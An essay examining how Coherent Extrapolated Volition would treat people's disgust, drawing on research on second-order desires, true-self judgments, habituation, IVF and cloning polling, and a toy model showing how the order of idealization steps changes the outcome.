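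### What people want for their own disgust

Research on whether people resemble Ruth or Tom is indirect. *Attitudes toward emotions* (Harmon-Jones et al., 2011) measured how people feel about anger, sadness, joy, fear and disgust. These attitudes were separate, so a person who hates feeling angry may not mind feeling disgusted. According to a summary by Harmon-Jones, Szymaniak and Harmon-Jones (2023), most people like joy and dislike the other four, and individual differences are stable over time.

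People who dislike disgust more also tend to feel more of it. In one of the 2011 studies, participants looked at pictures that evoke particular emotions, and those with a more negative attitude to disgust reported more disgust at the disgusting pictures. By contrast, people who felt more anger tended to dislike anger less. The disgust result is a correlation, so disliking disgust may make it feel worse, or people who feel it strongly may have more to dislike.

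An AI would be mistaken to treat dislike of disgust as a wish to be rid of it. It would then remove disgust from most people's extrapolated selves, perhaps most readily from those who feel it most. Almost everyone dislikes pain, but few would give up the ability to feel it once they had considered how it protects them from things like hot stoves. *Evaluations of emotions* argues that the 2011 scales measure whether people like a feeling and how they behave towards it, but not whether they think the emotion is good or bad. In four studies with 783 participants, scores on the 2011 scales were more closely related to how pleasant people found an emotion, and scores on a new set of scales to how useful they thought it was. Tom could find disgust horrible and still rate it highly on the new scales.

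A person can judge that disgust is useful without having a second-order desire to feel it. Ruth wants to stop feeling disgust at Anton but is happy to keep feeling it at sour milk, and questions about disgust in general would not reveal this. Inbar (2008) notes that many liberal, educated Westerners would give disgust no role in moral judgment. But they could hold that view without ever having considered whether they want to feel less disgust themselves.

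Many people may be in that position, and so resemble Frankfurt's wanton where disgust is concerned. The AI would then have to work out what they would wish for if the question came up, and the answer might depend on how it came up. Yudkowsky points out that uncertainty about what kind of person to be can affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions", and so greatly increase the spread of someone's volition. He adds that a wish to be better can also reduce it. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

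### The true self and the observer's values

A designer who can't find a clear wish may be tempted to ask who the person is deep down. Psychologists have studied how people answer that question about others, and we can learn a good deal about the people answering from what they say.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers see a person's true self more in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. Observers' own moral values also influenced what they took the true self to be. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans and replicated both findings.

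In the first study, participants read about someone who had changed for the better or the worse, for example in how he treated ethnic minorities. They could attribute the change to his true self (the deepest, most essential part of him) or to his surface self (what he had learned from society or other people). Lee and Feldman report that participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four changes for the better to the true self, compared with 2.14 out of four changes for the worse.

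The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives see differently, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian or an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change reflected the person's true self emerging. Liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave liberal changes 5.57 and conservative changes 6.63. This political effect was much larger than in the original study, which had only 201 participants.

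In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Nina Strohminger argues against explaining all this as vanity, because people are just as selectively positive about the true selves of others as about their own. The habit also affects judgments closer to the ones an AI would have to make. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) uses it to explain why observers' moral views influence what they think another person values, and whether they think he has shown weakness of will.

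A designer who thinks disgust at enhancement is a prejudice will therefore probably see Ruth's shame as the real Ruth, and Tom's revulsion as something he picked up from his parents or his church. A designer who agrees with Kass will see it the other way round, with Ruth's revulsion as her deepest response and her shame as something she picked up at university. Each designer could sincerely describe his result as the person Ruth or Tom wishes to be.

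An AI with a complete model of Tom's brain would have far more evidence than the participants, who were ordinary people reading short stories about strangers. But its designers would still have to define which patterns in that brain count as a wish about what kind of person to be, and which count as habit, fear or what Tom thinks he ought to say. They are likely to test their definition on examples and be satisfied with it when the results match their expectations.

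The story of Fred and Steve is such an example, because nearly every reader is against murder. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) describes a case on which readers disagree. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, one of the true-self researchers, wrote about Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the ex-gay movement whose homosexual desires conflicted with his convictions. Knobe observed that people's view of Pierpont's real self will depend on whether they think a gay life is valuable. The critic Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression "come from him".

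We can change Fred's story to match. This Fred *loves* Steve, believes that love between men is sinful, and hopes to become a celestial being who feels no such love. An extrapolated Fred with less of this love is horrified at his earlier self. The reasoning that removed Fred's hatred from his volition now removes his love. Many readers who were glad to see the hatred go will want to stop the AI here. They can say that this Fred's wish depends on a false belief about sin, which more knowledge would correct. That may well be true, but then he keeps his love only because he knows more. Without that knowledge, the condition about who he wishes to be would have removed it.

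Yudkowsky warns people not to extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, partly because humans are too inclined to interfere with other people's lives for their own good. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions, which is reasonable when the AI does the extrapolating. But humans still define "the person Tom wishes he were." They could at least give a lot of weight to what Tom says about himself, and test their definition on cases where they dislike the result. Designers who would let Ruth's shame remove her disgust should check whether they would also let Pierpont's convictions remove his desires.

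### Whether a good person feels disgust

Tom wants to keep his revulsion because he thinks a decent person would have it. CEV is based on what he would wish for if he knew more and thought longer, not on whether he is right about decency. But if there are good arguments that decent people don't need disgust, the extrapolated Tom will have heard them, and they may change his wish.

Philosophers who reject moral disgust usually accept disgust at rotten meat. They object to what moral disgust does to people. Clark and Fessler (2014), in *The role of disgust in norms*, summarize several versions of this objection. Nussbaum prefers anger to disgust and guilt to shame. Kelly thinks disgust has a "hair trigger", and that the danger of dehumanization rules it out even in a good cause. Paul Bloom, another of the true-self researchers, thinks moral judgments based on disgust are no more reliable than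 a coin toss, and that it could only do good if disgust suddenly disappeared.

The best of these arguments, from *Against the Yuck Factor*, which Kelly co-wrote, is that the sense of contamination makes disgust hard to contain or direct precisely. Tom, for example, began by objecting to a kind of surgery, and now he doesn't want to eat lunch next to Anton, who has done him no harm. On this view, a good person could campaign against enhancement because it hurts people who can't afford it, and still eat lunch with Anton.

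Clark and Fessler reply that the critics choose their examples selectively. People feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal and racism itself, as well as at the groups that critics list. Laws against interracial marriage, which once drew on disgust, now disgust people. Clark and Fessler think that every emotion, including empathy, can have good or bad effects depending on the circumstances. They also find circular reasoning in how scholars rank emotions. Scholars prefer anger to disgust partly because anger tends to produce guilt in its target while disgust produces shame, and they condemn shame partly because of its close ties to anger.

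This is a good answer to anyone who thinks disgust always serves bad causes. It is a weaker answer to the argument about aim, because disgust at a racist could spread to his children as easily as Tom's spread to Anton. Clark and Fessler do question how strong the evidence is that disgust dehumanizes. They think critics have relied too much on Rozin's theory that disgust protects people from reminders that they are mortal animals. That theory also fits Helen's case awkwardly, since an upload no longer has an animal body and ought to be the least disgusting person in the room. (The body on the floor is another matter.)

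On the other side, Kass thinks that people who can no longer feel repugnance lack a form of human wisdom. John Kekes takes a similar view of what he calls moral disgust, which he limits to reactions that nearly everyone in his society shares. According to *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May 2018), Kekes thinks this disgust helps maintain social order by marking "the kind of violation that threatens civilized life". He also thinks its absence needs explaining.

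This view has some merit. Imagine a man who sees a guard torture a prisoner, correctly judges that it is wrong, and reports it, but feels nothing. His judgment and conduct are faultless, yet most people would think something was missing in him. A critic of disgust can reply that he lacks pity or horror, neither of which involves a sense of contamination, and this seems right. The example shows that a good person is moved by cruelty, but it doesn't show that she has to feel disgust.

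The legal scholar Dan Kahan makes a bolder claim, that disgust is indispensable to moral perception. *Against the Yuck Factor* distinguishes two readings of this claim. It could mean that a society without disgust would still see moral outrages but lack a suitable way to respond to them, or that it wouldn't see them at all. May, who holds that disgust usually follows moral judgment, gives evidence against the second reading. His evidence includes two studies of brain activity in which people seemed to process the disgusting information after making the judgment, though both came from one laboratory and don't settle much by themselves. If he is right, a person without disgust would still recognize most wrongs. May does leave disgust a minor role in noticing facts, since somebody who had never felt it might not fully appreciate what witnessing a gruesome murder does to a child.

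Clark and Fessler defend a version of the first possibility. They think Kass is wrong to treat disgust as a detector of moral facts but right that it reveals how deeply a person holds her values. By showing disgust, she lets other people know that she has noticed a violation and disapproves, so a person who can't feel it is at a disadvantage among people who constantly judge one another. But they acknowledge that disgust signals commitment equally well whatever the values are. A bigot's disgust also communicates sincere commitment. The advantage gives Tom a reason to want *some* capacity for disgust, but no reason to think his disgust at enhancement belongs to a good character.

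Other philosophers ask whether disgust can be the correct response to anything moral. May counts Alexandra Plakias among those who think disgust is strongly involved in moral judgment, and cites Victor Kumar for the view that it can fit foul acts. An emotion can fit its object without being useful. Fear of a bear fits because the bear is dangerous, even if the fear makes a hiker trip. By the same standard, disgust would fit a wrong that really contaminates. Bribery is a plausible case, since an honest clerk who works among bribe-takers may well start taking bribes, and so has good reason to avoid them.

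Tom might say that enhancement spreads in the same way, because each enhanced worker puts pressure on the others to keep up. If so, it is competition that spreads, and physical contact with Anton doesn't spread it. Tom's disgust would fit an employer who demands implants much better than it fits Anton.

So perhaps a good person would have disgust but train it. Kahan, whom Clark and Fessler quote, wants liberals "not to obliterate disgust, but to reform its objects". The philosopher Charlie Kurth has asked how far anyone can cultivate disgust, which is partly an empirical question. The research May reviews suggests that moral convictions can create disgust. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health, and this isn't simply because the moral vegetarians were squeamish to begin with. Americans also seem to have become more disgusted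 by cigarettes after coming to see smoking as morally questionable.

In these examples, people acquire disgust that agrees with their convictions, which is easier than losing disgust that conflicts with them. Ruth already believes that her revulsion is wrong, and she still wipes her hand. This difficulty matters a great deal to the actual Ruth but less to her extrapolated self, because the AI can model Ruth as she would be if she succeeded in losing her revulsion.

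The arguments against disgust at people are strong, but those against disgust at acts or practices are much weaker. If Tom accepts these arguments, and if his idea of decency includes being fair to Anton, he should wish to be someone who is disgusted by enhancement but not by enhanced people. *Against the Yuck Factor* gives a reason to doubt that human disgust could stay limited in this way. An AI could extrapolate a version of Tom whose disgust does, but his reaction would no longer spread to whatever enhancement touched, so it might be closer to stern disapproval than to the feeling Tom wanted to keep.

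### Why a desire about desires should win

Even when someone's wish about her disgust is clear, it isn't obvious that the wish should prevail. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who sadistically wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. People who idealize preferences usually throw out the first desire and keep the second. Carlsmith asks what justifies this, since both are just desires, and a desire isn't more important because it is about another desire.

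The objection applies directly to CEV, because Yudkowsky says that a person's volition should take into account *only* those desires that she would want it to take into account. Her second-order desires can therefore rule out any of her other desires. Carlsmith adds that if a person's present wishes about herself determine how an AI idealizes her, those wishes are never open to criticism. Ruth's revulsion would be judged by whether she is ashamed of it, but she ought to be able to question the shame too, perhaps because of what she would lose by obeying it.

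Frankfurt's work suggests one answer. If second-order desires make Ruth a person, siding with her shame means siding with *her* against something that merely happens in her. But the notes from MIT call his definition a bit stipulative, since an adult without such desires would presumably still be a person. The answer also leads to a regress. Ruth might dislike being someone who polices her own reactions. If the higher desire always takes priority, this third-order desire overrides her shame, and her revulsion returns until she forms a fourth-order desire.

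Another answer is that only the second-order desire is relevant to the question. Ruth's revulsion is about Anton, while her shame is about whether an AI should count revulsion. Yudkowsky's order of evaluation fits this answer, because the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out what his volition wants. But ordinary desires often give people reasons to keep them. As long as Fred wants Steve dead, he has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him gentle, because taking it would let Steve live. Tom's revulsion likewise gives him a reason to stay revolted, since otherwise he might stop opposing enhancement.

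A better answer is that second-order desires often have more support from a person's other beliefs and values. Fred's wish to be free of hatred is supported by his belief that hatred is no reason to kill. Ruth's shame is supported by her views about how to treat people and by what she remembers of her grandfather. Her revulsion has no such support, and she would struggle to defend it. Her shame should win because of this support, not because it is second-order. If she wanted to lose her disgust only because it spoiled her lunch, her wish would still be second-order but would deserve no special authority. Tom's revulsion is first-order, yet a whole view of decency supports it.

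It also matters whether a person would approve of a change both before and after it. Approval afterwards is easy to get, as it was for the enlarged Helen. The mother with less love might be content, and so might Tom if an AI deleted his disgust, but he doesn't want to lose it now. Ruth wants to lose her revulsion while she still feels it, and would presumably be glad once it was gone.

These last two considerations justify giving many second-order desires more weight, but not a veto. Yudkowsky could accept this fairly easily, though he would have to weaken the word "only", because he already treats strength of feeling and settled philosophy as matters of degree when he combines different people's wishes. An AI could then discount a desire according to how firmly the person rejects it, which of her other beliefs support the rejection, and how much she would lose.

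Weighing desires this way gives a clear answer for Ruth and for Tom, but possibly not for Helen. Sometimes she envies her sister, who could talk over breakfast about being uploaded, and wishes she were as brave. At other times she doesn't want to become a woman who could leave her body behind without a shudder. Both wishes are sincere, and each agrees with other things she believes. If the AI asks which wish she would rather have, her answer depends on her mood. Unless one of CEV's other conditions changes that, it is indeterminate whether she would keep her revulsion, and an AI that chose between the two wishes would be deciding for her what kind of person to be.

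## What growing up together does to disgust

Helen has reflected alone so far, but CEV's fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". To meet it, the AI has to predict how people would influence one another over many years, through arguments, friendships and simply being around each other. Yudkowsky wants this partly for accuracy, since Helen's real future will have other people in it. He also thinks that some of what makes people kind comes from society, and that extrapolating individuals in isolation would leave it out. But other people can also make a person worse, so he allows CEV to leave out some social influences as not worth extrapolating. For instance, it need not "search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show".

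Some social influence is just information or argument that reaches Helen through a friend, but the rest is a new kind of influence. If she works beside uploads every day, her revulsion may wear off even if they never tell her anything she didn't know. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure.

### Cadavers and care homes

Dissecting a cadaver gives medical students heavy exposure to something disgusting. Rozin (2008), in *Hedonic "adaptation"*, gave first-year students questionnaires a few days before they began dissecting and again when they finished two or three months later, and could match both sets of answers for 47 of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average discomfort at touching a preserved dead body fell from 32 to 16. Their discomfort at touching a body that was still warm went from 44 to 49, a difference that could be chance.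 On a standard disgust questionnaire, their disgust at death and damage to the body also fell, from 17.4 to 15.5 on a scale from 8 to 32. Their disgust at food, animals and body products, at sex, and at contact with other people did not change significantly.

So the students got used to the kind of dead body they had handled, but to little else. Rozin thinks this makes evolutionary sense, because finding that one disgusting thing is harmless gives little reason to think others are.

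Rozin had no comparison group, and about two thirds of the class are missing from the results. But if answering the questions twice had lowered the scores, it should have lowered them for more than one kind of disgust, and only one kind fell. Self-selection is a bigger concern. Before they touched a cadaver, the students already scored 3.8 points lower on disgust at death than a group of Virginia undergraduates, a gap about twice as large as the drop after the dissection. Many members of a profession who seem calm about something revolting may therefore have been fairly calm about it when they started.

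Edgar, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term disgust habituation with limited generalisation in care home workers*, studied longer exposure. They compared 32 assistants in English care homes, who had done the job for two years on average, with 50 other people. The assistants reported less disgust at sources of infection, and those with more time in the job reported less still. When people see a disgusting picture beside a neutral one, they usually avoid the disgusting one, but the assistants did not, even when it showed something they were unlikely to meet at work. Their sexual and moral disgust was no lower than other people's. (The assistants who were most disgusted may have quit early, which would produce some of the same pattern.)

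The last result matters for Helen because Laakasuo and colleagues found that condemnation of uploading goes with sexual disgust, not with aversion to germs. The best evidence of habituation is therefore about a different kind of disgust. Care work exposes people to little that is sexually or morally repugnant, so sexual and moral disgust might also habituate with daily exposure, but we can't infer that they would from how people get used to soiled bedding.

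Habituation may also remove only part of Helen's disgust. She would mostly encounter uploads as voices and faces on a screen, and she would get used to those, but she wouldn't regularly watch a machine slice brains. If her disgust is as specific as the medical students' was, she could become entirely at ease with her uploaded colleagues and still be disgusted by the operation that produced them.

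Disgust also tends to fade more slowly than fear. Therapists treat phobias by exposure, for example by bringing a patient close to a spider until she calms down. According to *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, exposure can weaken disgust too, but it usually takes longer. Edgar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people avoided looking at a disgusting picture as much on the last of 24 trials as on the first, even though they soon got used to frightening pictures. Paying people to look didn't help. The evidence is mixed, however. In the experiment described in *Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?*, disgust was harder to extinguish when measured by behaviour, but one measure of brain activity suggested the opposite.

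Novara, Lebrun and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition and maintenance of disgust reactions in an OCD analogue sample*, suggest that disgust resists exposure partly because of how people acquire it. People come to dislike one thing because it has appeared together with another that they already find disgusting. Exposure shows a patient who is afraid of a spider that it doesn't hurt her as she expected, but a patient who is disgusted by it may have no particular expectation to disprove.

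An AI could extrapolate Helen through forty years among uploads as easily as through four. But if disgust fades slowly, the result may depend on which it chooses, and "farther" doesn't specify how many years to use.

It also couldn't rely only on what Helen says. Edgar and colleagues note that people can start to rate their disgust lower while still looking away as much as before, perhaps because they guess what the researchers hope to hear. Helen would feel similar pressure in an office full of uploads. She would soon notice that decent people don't shudder at their colleagues, and she might stop mentioning her disgust years before she stopped feeling it.

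### Test-tube babies

People who expect revulsion to fade usually turn to history, since experiments can't follow a whole society for decades. Their favourite example is in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In *How Wise Is Repugnance?*, the economist Bryan Caplan says the procedure sounds repugnant when described, but thinks that seeing happy parents with their baby shows how foolish the repugnance was. *Scared of CRISPR?*, an article in The Conversation, uses the same history to suggest that fears of newer medical technologies can fade too.

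The polling evidence is less clear. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a Harris poll from 1969, nine years before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born on 25 July 1978. Between the poll and her birth, the US government suspended funding for IVF research and Congress considered outlawing it. Gallup and Harris both polled Americans in the first week of August 1978, and the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for the US health department, includes their results. Recent figures come from Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* and from the Pew Research Center (2024).

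| Poll | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 1969 | Are test-tube babies "against God's will"? | A majority said yes | Reason |
| Gallup, August 1978 | Favor or oppose the operation? | 60% favored, 27% opposed | Ethics Advisory Board |
| Harris, August 1978, women only | Approve or disapprove? | 52% approved, 24% disapproved | Ethics Advisory Board |
| Pew, April 2024 | Is access to IVF a good or bad thing? | 70% good, 8% bad | Pew Research Center |
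| Gallup, May 2024 | Morally acceptable or wrong? | 82% acceptable, 10% wrong | Gallup |

Each of these polls used a different question, so they don't trace a single opinion over time. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the public approved of IVF from the start, and that people rewrite history when they tell the usual story of revulsion giving way to familiarity. The 1978 figures support this argument, because habituation can't have produced 60 percent approval in two weeks. Perhaps opinion had softened during the 1970s, or the birth of a healthy girl had answered the main worry. Some people may also have wanted infertile couples to have IVF even though they thought it was against God's will.

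The early approval of IVF was conditional. In the Harris poll, 85 percent of women thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, but only 21 percent would have offered it to unmarried couples and 11 percent to gay men or lesbians. Sixty-three percent wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects.

Approval has probably risen since then, but that may not mean many individuals changed their minds. In 1978, 71 percent of people under 30 favored IVF, compared with 47 percent of those aged 50 and over. By 2024 nearly everyone in the older group had died. A society can lose a revulsion because the people who feel it die and their grandchildren never acquire it. The difference matters for CEV because the AI is supposed to work out what Helen would come to want, not what somebody born fifty years after her would want in her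 place.

Opinion on one part of the controversy, the destruction of unused embryos, has hardly changed. IVF commonly produces more embryos than a couple uses. In 1978, 45 percent of the women in the Harris poll would have let doctors discard the extra ones and 40 percent would not. In 2024, 49 percent of Americans told Gallup that destroying frozen embryos was morally acceptable and 43 percent that it was wrong. These questions differ too, but people were about as divided as in 1978, even though Kiefer, in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, counts more than a million IVF births in the first 25 years. Many people have no firm view. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), four in ten neither favored nor opposed a law against destroying the embryos.

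Kass was an early opponent of IVF. In the title of a 1971 article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he asked whether making babies this way meant "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn". In his paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, written after Louise Brown's birth, he accepted IVF for infertile couples like her parents. He thought the risks to the child were acceptable if they were no greater than in ordinary conception. The loss of embryos didn't trouble him much in such cases, because more than half of naturally fertilized eggs also fail to implant or are soon lost.

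Kass still opposed most experiments on embryos, and here he appealed to repugnance. He asked his readers to imagine that embryos turned out to be a delicacy, a "human caviar". He supposed that readers would recoil, and took this to show that an embryo is not mere stuff. So he gave up one objection for reasons he could state, but kept a revulsion that he thought those reasons didn't address. His change of mind looks more like learning than desensitization, because so little time had passed.

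### Other revulsions

Same-sex relationships are the other standard example. In the 1990s most Americans opposed same-sex marriage. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that in Gallup's latest poll 65 percent favor it and 62 percent consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable. But support for same-sex marriage was six points higher in 2022 and 2023, and moral acceptance hasn't been lower since 2016. According to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, Democrats are 46 points more likely than Republicans to accept such relations. The two groups have lived through the same decades in the same country, so growing up together evidently doesn't guarantee the same reactions.

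Revulsion at human cloning has barely changed. In February 1997, CNN/Time's *America* (1997) found that 89 percent of American adults considered it morally unacceptable and 74 percent thought it was against God's will. In Gallup's yearly polls, 88 percent called it morally wrong in 2001 and 86 percent in 2026. The obvious explanation is that there has been no Louise Brown of cloning, so nobody has had a cloned person to get used to. However, cloned animals have existed for about thirty years, and acceptance of animal cloning fell from 31 percent in 2001 to 27 percent in 2026, after reaching 40 percent in 2018. (Few people have knowingly met a cloned sheep either.)

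Some revulsions have grown, including revulsion at slavery. Slavery was legal and ordinary in much of the world for most of recorded history, and now it horrifies almost everyone. Many of the people who turned against it had lived around it all their lives, so familiarity doesn't always dull a moral reaction.

Concern about cruelty to animals may be growing too. Gallup found that acceptance of medical testing on animals was at a record low in 2026, at 45 percent according to the news site Zeale (2026). But acceptance of birth control and gambling also reached record lows in the same poll, so the fall may come from a general turn against permissive attitudes and have little to do with animals.

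### From IVF to uploading

Caplan would give repugnance less weight when its object is unfamiliar or involves the inner workings of the body, when other people encourage the repugnance, and when we easily get used to the object. He thinks cloning meets all four criteria. Uploading clearly meets the first two, and he would probably expect it to meet the others.

The fourth criterion is the doubtful one. Caplan defends it by saying that we often get used to things because we learn they aren't as bad as we had imagined. A reader of his essay replied that soldiers in the Second World War got used to committing atrocities and wrote home to brag about them. Those soldiers hadn't learned that atrocities were less bad than they had imagined. Kass, in the essay that Caplan is criticizing, grants that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, but adds "not always for the better".

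The examples are also a biased sample. Caplan's list of repugnances that people were right to overcome includes vaccination, caesarean sections, interracial marriage and Indian food, and nearly all his readers will be glad people got over these. To estimate how often fading revulsion is an improvement, someone would have to list past revulsions without looking at how they turned out, including any that people lost and should have kept. That would be hard, because people who have gone numb to something don't remember the change as a loss.

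Even without this bias, IVF would be a poor guide to uploading. In 1978 doctors debated whether IVF could produce a normal baby, and Louise Brown's health was evidence that anyone could understand. A cheerful upload is much weaker evidence that uploading works, since we can't tell from what a copy says whether it is conscious or whether it is Helen. People who got used to uploads would come to treat them as survivors, perhaps rightly, but without having found out whether they are.

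The revulsion at same-sex relationships was also mostly a reaction to what other people did. Its decline makes it likely that Helen would stop recoiling from her uploaded colleagues, but is weaker evidence about whether she would join them. The IVF polls are more relevant to that question, because in 1978 Gallup also asked people about their own choices. Fifty-three percent said they would use IVF if they were unable to have a child, and 36 percent said they would not. Among those who would not, 18 percent still favored it for others, but 69 percent opposed it. People's judgment of IVF mostly matched their preference for themselves, so if her colleagues' company softened Helen's judgment of uploading, it might well soften her own preference against it too.

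### Growth and drift

If Helen's revulsion fades around other people, she may have come to see uploading more clearly, which would be growth. Or it may have faded only through repetition, fashion or a wish to fit in, which would be drift. CEV needs a way to distinguish growth from drift so that it can leave out influences that aren't worth extrapolating.

People tend to call a change growth when they like the result. When Gallup's figures fell in 2026, the Catholic bishop James Conley, quoted by Zeale, welcomed a "trend toward more sound moral reasoning". Many people who saw the earlier rise as moral progress will see the fall as a relapse. A useful test of growth would have to work without first deciding who is right.

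The AI could ask whether Helen would endorse the change in hindsight. This test works for Fred and his boxes because he wants the diamond throughout. It works badly when the change affects what a person cares about, as it did with the enlarged Helen, whose approval was to be expected. The soldiers who bragged about atrocities also endorsed what they had become. But if Helen had been comfortable among uploads for ten years and still wished she had kept her old reaction, the AI would have good reason to suspect drift.

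It could instead check whether she would have endorsed the change if someone had described it to her beforehand. The medical students probably pass this test, because they chose a profession in which getting used to bodies is useful. But much growth fails the test because it lies beyond what Yudkowsky calls short distance. Many parents who are happy at their son's wedding to another man would have been appalled thirty years ago to hear that they would be. Some drift also passes the test, as when a recruit asks his instructors to harden him so that he can kill without hesitation.

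A more promising test is whether Helen would keep her new attitude after learning what caused it. Suppose she no longer minds the idea of uploading, and the AI tells her the cause was years of talking to her uploaded sister, who is as funny and irritable as ever. She would probably be content with that. If she learned instead that an uploading company had paid to put lovable uploads in every drama she watched, she might want her old reaction back. The test doesn't assume that uploading is good or bad, and it also applies to her original revulsion, which may have come from a horror film she saw at age nine.

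This test fails if the change has also altered how she judges causes. Someone who has gone thoroughly numb can learn exactly how that happened and not mind. The test may also reject good attitudes that have silly origins. A man who lost a prejudice by watching a sitcom might be embarrassed to learn this, but he has no reason to readopt the prejudice.

People can also disagree about how to describe a cause. Catholic News Agency's *Catholic support for IVF falls below 50% when Church teaching explained* covers a poll of 1,000 Catholic voters, most of whom supported access to IVF at first. After the pollsters explained the Church's teaching, opinion shifted 14 points against IVF. The agency, which belongs to the broadcaster that commissioned the poll, presents this as the effect of informing people. A supporter of IVF could call it deference to authority and say that the voters were better informed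 before. A voter who knew exactly what had happened could accept either description, and might well choose the one that suited her present view of IVF.

Requiring a change to pass all three tests would exclude the soldiers' numbness, which they would presumably have rejected in advance. It would also exclude many of the changes people are proudest of, for the same reason. Requiring only one test would allow almost any change.

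The AI could also check what Helen still reacts to. If she has learned that uploads are people like her sister, she should be disturbed when a company copies somebody against his will or deletes an upload to save money. If she has merely gone numb, she may not mind either. The persistent disagreement about embryos suggests that Americans did not go numb to everything connected with IVF. This check also relies on a view about what ought to disturb people, but Helen and an enthusiast for uploading could probably agree on those two cases.

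The tests apply only to a change that the AI has already predicted, and whether it predicts one may depend on the society it imagines. The phrase "grown up farther together" doesn't specify who else is in that society. Helen's revulsion could last, as revulsion at human cloning has, if nobody there has been uploaded, but she may get used to uploads within a few years if they are her neighbours.

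## How the order of the steps changes the result

In his defence of idealization, Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, though he has no desire for any now. Indifference like this is easy to correct, because sooner or later someone will offer him a slice and he will try it. If pineapple disgusted him, he would refuse it and might never find out that he would like it.

Mistaken attraction usually corrects itself, since a man who wrongly expects to love pineapple will try it and be disappointed. Mistaken disgust tends to last longer because it makes people refuse the experiences that could change it. Fear does this too, but someone who is afraid of water can start at the shallow end of the pool, whereas a little of a disgusting thing can be nearly as bad as a lot. Disgust can even make people not want information, as with the travellers who would rather not have heard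 where their water had been.

Whether Helen's revulsion changes may therefore depend on *when* somebody offers her an experience. Today she would refuse to spend an afternoon with an upload, but next month, after learning more about the procedure, she might agree. If the only invitation comes today, she will never go. Her final attitude is then path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order of the steps even when the steps are the same. CEV's formula lists several conditions, and an AI has to apply them all to Helen in some order.

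### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the order could matter. In it, Helen's aversion to uploading is a number from 0 (no aversion) to 1 (the strongest possible aversion). It starts at 0.8, and three steps can change it.

- *Information* (I) lowers her aversion by 0.2.
- *Exposure* (E), such as a year of working beside uploads, halves it. Helen refuses exposure if her aversion is above 0.7, and nobody offers it again.
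- *Endorsement* (W, for the person she wishes she were) settles whether she keeps it. If her aversion is above 0.5, she decides that it is part of who she is, and it stays at that level permanently. Otherwise she decides she would be better off without it, and it falls to 0.

The table gives her aversion after each step, for all six orders.

| Order | After the first step | After the second | At the end |
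|---|---|---|---|
| I-E-W | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| I-W-E | 0.6 | 0.6, now permanent | 0.6 |
| E-I-W | 0.8, exposure refused | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E-W-I | 0.8, exposure refused | 0.8, now permanent | 0.8 |
| W-I-E | 0.8, now permanent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| W-E-I | 0.8, now permanent | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the order I-E-W removes her aversion. Information makes her willing to work with uploads, a year of working beside them halves her remaining aversion, and she then chooses to drop the rest. In I-W-E she learns the same facts but decides whether to keep her aversion while it is still strong, so the year with uploads comes too late to affect that decision. In E-I-W she refuses to work with uploads at the start. She would have agreed after learning the facts, but nobody asks her again.

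Offering Helen exposure a second time changes that result. In the order E-I-E-W, she refuses exposure when her aversion is 0.8, information lowers her aversion to 0.6, and she accepts the second offer. Exposure then lowers her aversion to 0.3, and endorsement removes it. If her aversion instead began at 0.65, she would accept exposure straight away, and four of the six original orders would end at 0.

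An AI could ignore Helen's refusals, since it is only predicting what she would come to want and can model a Helen who spent the year with uploads even if the real Helen would have refused. Without the refusal rule, every order that begins with exposure ends at 0, but the other four results don't change, because endorsement is permanent. However, a Helen who has been through something the real Helen would have refused is a more questionable guide to what the real Helen wants.

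A person who decides in ignorance which of her desires to keep is in much the same position as Fred when he asks for box A, so information should come before endorsement. This excludes all three orders that end at 0.8. E-I-W ends differently from I-E-W only because nobody asks Helen a second time, which is a strange rule for an ideal procedure. The remaining orders, I-E-W and I-W-E, differ on whether Helen should decide what to do with her revulsion before or after she has lived among uploads. If she decides before, she doesn't know what they are like as colleagues, but by the time she finds out, habit has already removed half of the revulsion. Kass would presumably want her to decide before, and Caplan after.

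Repeating the invitation until she accepts also biases the result, because she gets to reconsider a refusal but not an acceptance. In the model, each exposure can reduce her revulsion but never increase it. A fairer procedure would also repeatedly offer experiences that might strengthen her revulsion, such as hearing Kass at his most persuasive.

Real preferences do depend on order to some extent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people's answers to surveys changed with the order and wording of the questions. Some researchers model this with operations that don't commute, which means that doing A and then B gives a different result from doing B and then A. (The toy model contains a small example. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.8 and then halving gives 0.3, but halving first and then subtracting gives 0.2.)

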